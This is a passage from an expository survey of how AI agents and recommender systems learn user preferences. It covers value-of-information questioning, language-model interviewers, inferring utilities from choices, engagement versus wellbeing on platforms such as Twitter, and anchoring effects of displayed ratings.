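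The 60% question isn't worth asking. It takes the traveller as much effort as a perfect question but yields less than a seventh of the improvement. Asking it three times isn't worthwhile either. Even if the errors are independent, the three answers together are worth only about 5.7, while the effort of giving them comes to 15. The agent would do better to ask one good question, even if it takes more effort to answer. If laying out both tickets with their hours and fares raised the effort to 8 but made the answer right 80% of the time, the question would have a net gain of 5.6.

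The answer in the last row of the table is right 53% of the time, so it carries a little information, but hearing "I'd rather save money" would not shift the probabilities enough to change the booking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that offer help unasked, states the general rule that an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the user has authorised, or the value of any later action. Authorisation is included because a user's "yes, go ahead" may be valuable even when the agent already knew what the user wanted.

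### How software picks the next question

In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr turned this calculation into a way of running an interview, which they called adaptive utility elicitation. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, set out the version that recommender systems can use:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the utility functions a user might have, usually built from earlier users.
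2. For each possible question and each possible answer to it, revise the distribution and find the item that would then be best.
3. Average over the answers to get the value of each question, and ask the one with the highest value.
4. Revise the distribution using the actual answer, and repeat until no remaining question is worth asking. Then recommend the best item.

The revisions use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each utility function by the chance that a user with that function would have given that answer. This requires a model of how people answer. In a common one, a user offered several items picks item *i* with a probability proportional to *e*^(*u*ᵢ/τ), where *u*ᵢ is the item's utility and τ sets the amount of noise. If τ is 40, the money-saver, who values the cheap flight 40 points above the direct one, picks it about 73% of the time. The time-saver, who values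 the direct flight 70 points above the cheap one, picks it about 85% of the time. So people answer least reliably when the options are close in utility, which is also when a wrong choice loses them the least utility.

This procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too soon. Suppose an overnight flight is worth 100 to a traveller who can sleep on planes and has no meeting the next morning, and 0 to anyone else. A daytime flight is worth 60 to everyone. If each condition holds independently with probability one half, the overnight flight has an expected utility of 25. Learning that the traveller can sleep on planes raises this only to 50, as does learning that there is no meeting, so the agent would still book the daytime flight after either answer alone. Each question is therefore worth nothing by itself, and an agent that looks one question ahead would ask neither. Asking both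 is worth 10 on average, because a quarter of travellers would switch to a flight they value 40 points more. If each question reduces utility by 3 and the agent asks the second only after a favourable first answer, the questions reduce utility by 4.5 on average, leaving a net gain of 5.5.

In 2002, Craig Boutilier treated the whole interview as one problem, a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state is the user's utility function, the actions are the questions and the final choice, and the answers are clues to the state. A solution is a plan that gives the best next step for every set of beliefs the agent might reach. Such a plan is hard to compute because there are so many possible conversations. Asking five questions from a list of ten, in any order and with two possible answers each, can produce nearly a million. Most systems therefore still look only one question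 ahead.

Even that becomes hard with a large catalogue. A million items make about 500 billion pairs, and to value one pair the agent has to search the whole catalogue for the best recommendation after each possible answer. Paolo Viappiani and Boutilier found a shortcut in 2010. The agent starts with any two items and works out what it would recommend if the user picked each one. It replaces the pair with those two recommendations, repeats this until the pair stops changing, and then asks the user to choose. They proved that, if users answer without error, the replacement never makes the question less valuable.

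Vendrov and colleagues removed the need to search the catalogue at each step by letting the two items be imaginary, with features that can take any value. A computer gradually adjusts the features to raise the value of the question, then replaces each imaginary item with the nearest real one. In their experiments, this matched the best earlier methods and could handle much larger catalogues. They also used it to generate comparisons that mention only a few features, which are easier to answer, especially aloud. The method assumes that a user's utility is a weighted sum of an item's features. They argue that software can learn features for which this is roughly true.

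Martin and colleagues drop the explicit model of the user. Instead, they train one neural network to predict how a user will answer a question, given the conversation so far, and another to predict how good the final recommendation will be. The value formula needs only those two predictions. Their system also looks several questions ahead by simulating possible continuations of the current conversation, which takes far less computing than planning for every conversation in advance. It treats ending the session as one of the possible answers, so it accounts for fatigue without anyone having to guess how much each question burdens the user. Training requires a large record of past interviews, each with a measure of how satisfied the user was. If a company uses clicks or watch time as that measure, the system will learn to ask whatever questions increase them.

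### Language models as interviewers

All these methods choose from prepared questions about a fixed list of features, but a language model can write its own questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed people by inventing examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended ones. The interviews covered which articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes either being interviewed or giving information in a more traditional way, such as writing a paragraph about their preferences or labelling existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted how they would judge new cases.

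Interviewing improved the predictions in all three areas, although for email addresses only the invented examples gave a statistically significant gain. The interviews did better than a paragraph written by the user in six of ten comparisons of final accuracy, and in seven of ten when the researchers also counted how fast accuracy rose. Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraph in all three areas, though the study was too small to confirm this for the bread problem. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. Each method had 20 to 30 participants per area, so the results are stronger evidence for interviewing in general than for any ranking of the three styles.

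The email task shows why a written instruction can fail even when its author makes an effort. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant could judge the ".edu" address on seeing it, but hadn't thought of such addresses when writing the rule. An agent can catch such omissions by showing the user a few borderline cases, without taking much of the user's time.

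In the GATE experiment, the model chose questions by its own judgment and stopped when time ran out. The later paper *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has the language model propose several questions, then calculates which one has the highest expected information gain. This is the uncertainty about the user's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew what the user was like. In the paper's example, the software is trying to guess a famous man. The answer to "Is he European?" is uncertain (0.97 bits), but only 0.17 bits would remain if the software knew who the man was, so the question should yield 0.80 bits. "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" has a similarly uncertain answer (0.89 bits), but 0.88 bits would remain, because the model can barely predict which kind of metal Barack Obama, for example, prefers. That question should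 therefore yield only about 0.01 bits.

They tested the method on the game of 20 Questions. GPT-4o guessed 45 of 100 animals when simply told to ask informative questions, and 93 with the full method. Across all the models and categories, the average improvement was 37 percentage points. When GPT-4o chose among the same candidate questions by its own judgment, it guessed 70 animals, so calculating which question to ask also helped. A bigger problem was that the models often proposed animals that earlier answers had already ruled out. Without a filter to remove them, GPT-4o's score fell to 25. These models are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

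The researchers also had the software ask 200 simulated film-watchers five multiple-choice questions each, and they report that this led to better recommendations than simple prompting. Another method, which looked only for questions with uncertain answers, did no better than prompting. Film tastes are less clearly defined than animals, so presumably more of the answers were uncertain for the same reason as the one about metal.

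Information gain still ignores how much an answer would improve the agent's decision. A question may halve the uncertainty about a user's favourite airline but be unable to change the booking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the language model estimate the value of each question, as defined above. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then writes a few questions with fixed answers and re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer. The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds a set penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

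Their tests included guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, shopping online, and predicting which of three flights a person would choose after seeing five of that person's earlier choices. They compared the method with agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that asked until their confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned of these agents in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. In a test that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with illnesses, worth 10, it scored 14.14 when the penalty was low, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. A single threshold can't suit both tasks because a wrong diagnosis is worse than a wrong animal, a difference the value calculation includes automatically.

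Dong and colleagues describe the method as having no parameters to tune, but someone still has to set the cost of a question on the same scale as its benefit. They chose that cost themselves and tried several values. In a real product, nobody knows how many points of flight quality ten seconds of a traveller's attention is worth.

The method also depends on accurate probabilities, and Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to be overconfident about a few possibilities. Suppose the flight agent is 95% sure that the traveller is a money-saver, when the right figure is 60%. It will calculate that even a perfect answer is worth only 3.5, less than the cost of 5 for asking, so it will book the cheap flight without asking. The true expected utility of that booking is 68, compared with 96 if it had asked. An overconfident agent therefore asks too little, and it can't detect the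 mistake from its own calculation.

The newer results also call for caution because their users were simulated. Choudhury and colleagues had a second language model play the user, and Dong and colleagues gave each traveller in their flight test a fixed formula for scoring flights. Such users never get bored, and their preferences don't shift with the wording. The GATE experiment is older and used a cruder method, but its users were real people.

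### Whether agents make preferences cheap to learn

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents are sharply reducing the effort needed to learn people's preferences. If they are right, some markets could adopt designs that economists have long recommended but rarely managed to set up. For example, a central system could match job seekers with employers far better than a search page does, but each side must submit a long ranking of the other, and few people will do that. An agent could produce the ranking from a short conversation.

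A language model can write a good question and interpret a rambling answer for almost nothing, work that used to take a trained interviewer. But answering still takes effort from the user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish failures where the agent misreads the user from failures where the user cannot put what they want into words. Better models should steadily reduce the first kind. They help with the second only to the extent that they can draw out what the user wants, for instance by asking about a borderline case like the ".edu" address, and each attempt uses up some of the user's patience.

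Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, takes nearly the opposite view of where this leads, arguing that once agents can carry out transactions easily, stating and learning preferences becomes the main bottleneck. The two views are more compatible than they sound, because learning preferences can become much easier and still be the main obstacle if everything else has become easier still.

Experiments suggest that an assistant can ask far fewer questions under favourable conditions. Huang and colleagues gave each bidder in a simulated auction a language-model assistant, which asked the bidder questions and then bid for bundles of goods. Their best design reached nearly efficient results with up to five times fewer questions than a classical method that learns bidders' values one bundle at a time. The assistant estimates the value of bundles it hasn't asked about, and bids only 75% of each estimate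 so that its user doesn't overpay. But the bidders were also language models, each working from a written description of its preferences, so the experiments did not test the method on users who cannot put their preferences into words.

Rusak and colleagues, three of the five economists behind the claim, tested it on real people. Before ranking the 50 tasks, each participant wrote a short description of the kinds they liked and disliked. A language model used this to estimate a probability *p* for each task. At this probability, the person would be indifferent between getting the task for certain and a gamble that gives their favourite task with probability *p* and their least favourite otherwise, so *p* can serve as the task's utility. The resulting rankings were much closer to people's own than chance would produce, and closest for the people who had sorted most carefully. The model had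 some help, because each person's favourite task was taken from their own ranking.

Two days later, 704 of the participants came back and chose among tasks that three allocation rules had picked for them. One rule used the model's utilities, another used the person's own ranking, and the third gave them the single task they had applied for, if nobody else won it. When few people wanted the same tasks, about 45% chose the task they had applied for, and the task based on the model's utilities was the least popular. Under heavy competition, a larger share chose the model-based task, but the one based on people's own rankings was the most popular. These figures support the claim that a short description becomes a more useful substitute as competition grows, which is weaker than Rusak and colleagues' conclusion that participants preferred the model's matches when competition was high. The three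 rules also share out tasks differently, so the choices don't show how much of the result came from the descriptions.

Errors in what the agent has learned may matter more as the number of features grows. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, analyses a dating service in which software models of people meet on their behalf, and applies the same reasoning to hiring and house-hunting. Each person is a point in a space with *k* dimensions, one for each trait. The user is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, candidates are spread evenly through it, and closer candidates are better matches. The software measures every trait of the user and the candidates with some random error, then picks the candidate who appears closest. The alternative is for the user to meet a few candidates at random and choose the best, which Liang assumes the user can do without error.

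Liang proves that for any level of error, some finite number of meetings beats the software, even if the software can search an unlimited pool. With one trait and a small error (a standard deviation of 0.05), it takes 17 meetings. As the number of traits grows, the meetings needed fall to two. This is because nearly all random points in a high-dimensional space are about equally far from the centre, so candidates differ little in true distance, and the one who looks closest does so mostly because of random error. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates, two meetings beat the software once there were about 150 traits.

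The advantage described by the theorem is tiny. With 150 traits, a single random candidate is on average 0.993 from the centre, and the closer of two is at 0.990. Both ways of searching are almost useless by then, though one is slightly better. The errors are also large. Liang keeps the error in each trait fixed as traits are added, but candidates differ less on each trait because they all have to fit inside the same ball. At 150 traits, the combined error on a trait has about 15 times the variance of the real differences between people. An agent whose errors were small compared with those differences would do much better.

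Liang acknowledges that how far the result applies depends on how many features matter. If a handful decide the match, or if most can be predicted from a few others, the effective number of dimensions is small and a wide search helps. The flights in the test by Dong and colleagues had eight features, and many travellers probably care about three or four. A home or a partner is closer to Liang's case of many independent traits, so the user and the agent may learn more from a few visits or meetings than from another page of questions. An agent could combine the two by drawing up a shortlist for the user to visit, but Liang suspects that this adds little when there are very many such traits, because the shortlist would be close to a random sample.

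Wide searches also favour options that are easy to describe. In an extension of the model, the software has good data on half the candidates and poor data on the rest. Although the two halves suit the user equally well, the software picks a well-documented candidate more than half the time, and almost always when there are many traits. A home buyer's agent who knew the buyer's tastes perfectly could still keep passing over houses with listings that give little detail.

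Adding candidates improves the user's best match only up to a limit, but Liang finds no such limit for improving accuracy. For any fixed number of traits, the expected distance to the best match approaches zero as the errors do, provided the pool is large enough. An agent that can already search every listing in a city therefore has more to gain from a question that helps it learn more accurately what the buyer wants than from another thousand houses.

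## Learning from what people choose

When a user is no longer willing to answer questions, an agent can still study what the user has already chosen. Past bookings take no extra effort from the user, and there may be hundreds of them. To learn from them, the agent needs a rule that connects the choices it observes to the user's utilities, which it cannot observe.

### From choices to utilities

Interviewing software already uses such a rule to interpret answers. For two options A and B, it is

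P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))).

Here β, the inverse of the noise τ, measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher utility. If β is zero, every choice is a coin toss, and if β is very large, the person almost never picks the worse option. The agent looks for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable.

Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this rule separately, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Economists usually attribute the randomness to the observer's ignorance. In their account, the traveller always picks the flight they prefer that day, but the observer doesn't know everything that affects the choice, such as a headache or a friend who lives near the stopover. Machine-learning researchers more often treat the randomness as part of how the person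 chooses. The formula is the same, but an agent that always books the traveller's usual favourite would choose better than the traveller if the exceptions were mistakes, and worse if there were good reasons for them.

The method can work on a large scale. The biggest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

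Choices alone reveal less about how strong a preference is than about which option is preferred. Suppose A is better than B by 2 units of utility, and β is 1. The rule predicts that the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻²), or about 88%. If the gap is 1 and β is 2, the prediction is again 88%. The formula depends only on the product of the gap and β, so no number of choices between A and B can distinguish a strong preference followed erratically from a mild one followed consistently. An agent serving one person can often ignore this, because A is the better option either way. But if it has to pick a restaurant for two friends who disagree, it can't tell from their past choices which of them would mind more.

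Money can sometimes supply the missing scale. Suppose a direct flight saves three hours, and a traveller picks it half the time when it costs $90 more and 88% of the time when it costs $60 more. The even split implies that three hours are worth $90, so *v* is $30 an hour. At the lower price the direct flight is $30 better, and the 88% choice rate gives a β of about 2/30 per dollar. This calculation assumes that the traveller is equally consistent at both prices.

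That assumption may fail when one page is more confusing than another. Developers train many language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard versions use one fixed β for all comparisons. The paper proposes a lower β wherever a bias is likely, so that doubtful choices count for less. Someone still has to identify those cases, and giving less weight to a biased choice doesn't correct the direction of the bias.

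Inferring preferences from choices also requires an assumption about how the noise is distributed, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell*. Suppose the cheap flight seems better to a traveller by 10 points on 60% of occasions, and the direct flight seems better by 40 points on the rest. The traveller usually picks the cheap flight but on average values the direct one 10 points more. The logistic rule would wrongly rank the cheap flight higher.

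To address this, they record how long each choice takes, since people generally decide faster when the options are further apart. The agent counts the choices made within one second, two seconds, and so on. If the traveller has not chosen the direct flight more often than the cheap one within any of these limits, they do not prefer the direct flight, whatever the shape of the noise. In the example, the choices of the direct flight come quickly, so the test fails and the agent should draw no conclusion. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another when training language models. Random interruptions should do little harm, but a page where one option takes longer to read could mislead the agent.

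### One record, many explanations

All these methods assume that people at least tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an agent could infer without that assumption. They modelled a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function and planner that together produce the observed behaviour count as an explanation of it.

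Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. For a traveller who has booked three long layovers, the possible explanations include these:

| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses | What would serve the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Any flight |
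| Exactly the flights they booked | Perfectly | More layovers |
| Anything but the flights they booked | By always picking the worst | No layovers |
| Short trips at a fair price | By giving the fare too much weight | Often a direct flight |

More data would not show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the agent knows what the person would do in every situation. The explanations all predict the same bookings and differ only in what they imply the agent should do for the traveller.

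When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program for any of the explanations can already generate the person's behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the first three rows. Those rows are therefore among the simplest explanations. A sensible explanation, like the last row, needs extra detail about how strongly each bias acts, such as why the social security digits in the experiment by Ariely and his coauthors affected prices for chocolate more than prices for wine.

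The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Even if it is wrong, simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we start from the true explanation, reverse everything the person wants, and also reverse the planner so that it seeks the worst outcome, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

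People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. For instance, an agent might assume that a booking cancelled within five minutes was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", since a few such assumptions may be enough to infer the rest from data.

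### What modest assumptions recover

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer a person's biases along with what the person wants. Their example is a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An agent shouldn't infer that the student wanted to miss it. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans fairly well or that the agent already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

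They tested the idea on simulated people who moved around a small grid containing good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half also chose with some randomness. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned and inferred which squares they valued. The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum. The network scored 90% on average when it learned from tasks where the person's wants were known, and 86% when it started from the assumption that people plan well. Without either, the scores were close to zero, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

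Assuming that everyone planned perfectly scored 67%, and assuming noisy but unbiased planning scored 80%. But Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because the neural network planned imprecisely. Replacing it with an exact calculation raised the score from about 87% to 98% for a simulated person who planned perfectly. That calculation scored at least 87% for every biased person who chose without noise, but only about 9% for an unbiased one whose choices were noisy. So in these tests, a wrong assumption about noise could lower the score far more than a wrong assumption about bias. Both methods also assume that a person's biases stay the same across tasks, which may not be true of real people.

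A user may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If the agent assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn the favourite by copying the latest choice. But the paper proves that the agent cannot reliably learn how much the person likes everything else. If the person instead keeps choosing by the logistic rule while their estimates improve, the agent can recover the relative utilities from how often they pick each genre, provided that it knows β. Occasional choices of the second-best genre show how close it is to the best, and the agent lacks this evidence if the person never makes them.

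Some biases cannot be detected from choices alone. Suppose a traveller notices only half of their good hotel stays and learns from what they notice. If two chains provide good stays 80% and 60% of the time, the traveller notices good stays only 40% and 30% of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this traveller's bookings follow exactly the same pattern as those of an accurate observer whose hotels really do provide good stays at those lower rates, if both start with the same beliefs. An agent that sees only bookings cannot tell the two travellers apart, though knowing how the stays turned out could help.

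Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to detect. If the agent arranges a run of bad outcomes from the user's favourite option, an unbiased user will abandon it, while a strongly biased user will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run can distinguish the two almost perfectly, provided that the user began with enough confidence in the option. The test fails for the traveller who overlooks good stays, because that traveller registers the bad ones accurately. Users also probably wouldn't agree to a series of bad hotels just so the agent could diagnose their bias.

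### Longer sessions, less benefit

A person may also want two incompatible things at once. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

They model a user as having two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Each item, such as a video or a post, is worth *v* to the reflective self while that self remains interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also takes time worth *W*. After any item, the impulsive self continues to the next without thinking, with probability *p*. Otherwise, the reflective self can choose to leave.

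On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then adds another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. So

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Let *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily harder to stop watching.

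| *p* | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the benefit falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, a visit does more harm than good, so the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. The platform records longer sessions until the user suddenly quits.

The platform can't predict this from session length. If it had instead improved its content so that *q* rose to 0.9 and *p* stayed at zero, users would also watch 10 items, with a net benefit of 10. Session length and net benefit can also diverge without impulse. A repair tutorial stretched over many videos might have *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.3. With *p* at zero, the user watches 10 items for a net benefit of 3, whereas a better tutorial with the original values would have given a net benefit of 5 in half as many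 items.

The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a fair guide when no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it has roughly equal value. They also warn against simply minimising *p*, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable.

A platform could ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. At *p* = 0.8, users want 5 items and watch 9, a gap of 4, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*). The platform could also check whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions. This analysis counts only the reflective self's gains, which is both a modelling choice and a judgment about whose wishes matter.

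### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a gap on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used Twitter, now X, at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

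Participants rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking picked tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Reading its selection made people feel worse about those opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so their behaviour suggested they preferred it. Survey participants preferred it only slightly overall, and for politics they preferred the alternative. People may be drawn into arguments on impulse, or participants may have given more high-minded answers than they believed, and the study can't determine which. The small positive result overall suggests that engagement is a weak guide to what people say they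 want, rather than a consistently misleading one.

The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. People who choose their feed deliberately may therefore see less of what the other side thinks.

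This drawback may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected. Civil tweets from the other side may have been rare in it. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility to opponents, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study compared the feeds at only one moment, so it could not measure how a feed changes its users.

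### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang tested how much an agent can learn from choices made carefully and with money at stake, unlike those of Twitter's users. Their 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. With those choices still in view, they spent at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose for them. Finally, they chose for themselves between 13 new but similar pairs. Two agents, both using Claude Opus 4.5, predicted these new choices, one from the participant's first 13 choices and the other from the prompt. Participants' bonuses could depend on the agents' decisions, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

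| What the agent received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt written by Claude from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices led to more accurate predictions than the prompt did. The difference is statistically solid but small, about one extra correct prediction in 33. The prompt raised accuracy by 6 percentage points over knowing nothing about the person, and the choices raised it by 9. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the more difficult pairs. Easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, revealed less because nearly everyone chose the same way.

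Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices themselves, so text can carry the same information. They were more than six times as long as people's own prompts and mentioned expected value much more often, whereas people wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. However, Claude wrote its prompts from people's choices. The result supports Ellis and Huang's view that people struggle to put their preferences into words, but it doesn't show that people could learn to write such prompts. Which model wrote the prompts also mattered. Prompts written by GPT-5.4 reached only 71%, although GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used Claude's prompts.

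Choices worked better than prompts for 46% of participants, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage among people whose decisions broke the standard theory of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The theory rules out this combination because both probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of what they were in the first. Each reversal of this general kind lowered the prompt-based agent's accuracy by 4.1 points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6.

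Participants also had to pick which of the two agents would decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from chance. With about 195 people in that comparison, the true figure could be between roughly 49% and 63%, so people may have some modest skill at choosing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were often wrong. A designer who lets users choose between describing and demonstrating their preferences shouldn't count on them to pick the better method.

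Lotteries make a clean test, but they are unusually simple. A standard economic model with the logistic choice rule and a single number for a person's attitude to risk correctly predicted 75% of the new choices, matching the AI's accuracy. When one number predicts a person's choices that well, two past choices can reveal a lot about what the person wants. But two choices between pairs can distinguish at most four kinds of people, and a traveller may have views on fares, hours, airlines and baggage. An instruction can also contain facts that no past booking would reveal, such as a meeting at nine or a new wheelchair.

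The design may also favor choices because the agent both learned from choices between pairs and was tested on predicting them. People's choices can disagree with the prices they give, so part of what the agent learned may be specific to the pairwise format. The scoring also treats each new choice as the right answer. If the reversals are mistakes that participants would regret, an agent that predicts them well will repeat them on the participants' behalf. On a platform like the one Kleinberg and colleagues describe, the most accurate predictor would keep offering users things they choose but later regret.

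Many agents will have both an instruction and a record of past choices, and the two will sometimes conflict. In the experiment, the agent given the prompt and the agent given the choices disagreed on about a quarter of the new pairs. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both, it followed the prompt in 67% of those conflicts, while GPT-5.4 followed it in 49% of its own conflicts. Two travel agents built on different models could therefore receive the same request and the same booking history and buy different tickets.

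## Measuring what recommendations do to people's wants

A traveller's booking history partly reflects what earlier software put at the top of the page. Researchers have studied the size of this influence by randomly changing what recommender systems show, then comparing what people choose, report and believe.

### Five effects of one suggestion

Suppose a booking site moves a small, little-known hotel to the top of a traveller's list and labels it "Recommended for you: 4.6 out of 5". The traveller may book it simply because they now see it, when otherwise they would not have scrolled that far. They may also take the 4.6 as evidence that the hotel is good. After the stay, they may give it 4.5 stars, when they would have given it 4 if they had not seen a rating. The stay may leave them with a lasting taste for small hotels. The site also learns from the booking and the rating, so it may show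 more small hotels even if the traveller's taste has not changed.

All of this makes the traveller look like someone who loves small hotels, but only part of it is a change in what they like. An experiment can isolate one effect by varying it and keeping the others constant.

| Effect | What the experiment must hold fixed | What it should vary |
|---|---|---|
| Making an item visible | How much the system expects the user to like the item | Whether the user sees it |
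| Informing the user | How often and how prominently the user sees the item | Whether the user learns that the system recommends it |
| Anchoring the rating | The item and the user's experience of it | The number on the screen when the user rates it |
| Changing lasting taste or opinion | What the user sees at the time of measurement | What the system showed earlier |
| Changing the system's data | The users and what they did | Whether the system learns from it |

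Ordinary records rarely meet these conditions. People watch more of the films that a site recommends, for example, but the site picked those films because it expected people to like them.

### The pull of a displayed rating

Anchoring is the easiest effect to isolate, because an experimenter can display a false prediction. Cosley and colleagues did this in 2003 on MovieLens, a film recommendation website, by asking users to rate films they had already rated. When the site showed no prediction, about 60% of the new ratings were consistent with the old ones, according to University of Michigan lecture slides. When it showed a prediction one point above or below the user's original rating, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction. But the users had seen these films some time before, so they may have relied on the prediction because they no longer remembered the films well.

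Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, removed the role of memory by having people rate something they had just watched. In their first study, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and told others 4.5. Both numbers were invented. Among people who saw a number before the episode, those shown 1.5 gave an average rating of 2.78 and those shown 4.5 gave 3.48, compared with 3.22 among people who saw no number.

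Other viewers saw the number only after the episode, and their averages were 2.88 and 3.43, a gap about as large. The number came too late to change how much they enjoyed the show, so it must have affected how they remembered their enjoyment or how they turned it into stars.

When the researchers described the system to some viewers as an early test version, the gap between the high and low groups fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. The later journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), concludes that the pull depends on how reliable the system seems, and so is more than a reaction to a number. That is plausible and fits the finding that relevant anchors move prices more than random ones do, but the sitcom evidence for it is thin. Each group had about 30 people, so the 0.45-star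 difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 0.35 and could easily be due to chance.

Two further studies used predictions from a working recommender. In one, 197 people watched a programme that the system had picked for them. Each person saw either the system's real prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. The average rating was 0.52 stars higher in the raised group than in the lowered group, or about 0.17 stars for each star of distortion. Showing the real prediction gave almost the same average rating as showing none. In the other study, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers shifted the displayed predictions by amounts between −1.5 and +1.5 stars. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star of distortion, in roughly a straight line. The effect varied a great deal between people, and a few rated jokes higher when the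 displayed prediction was lower.

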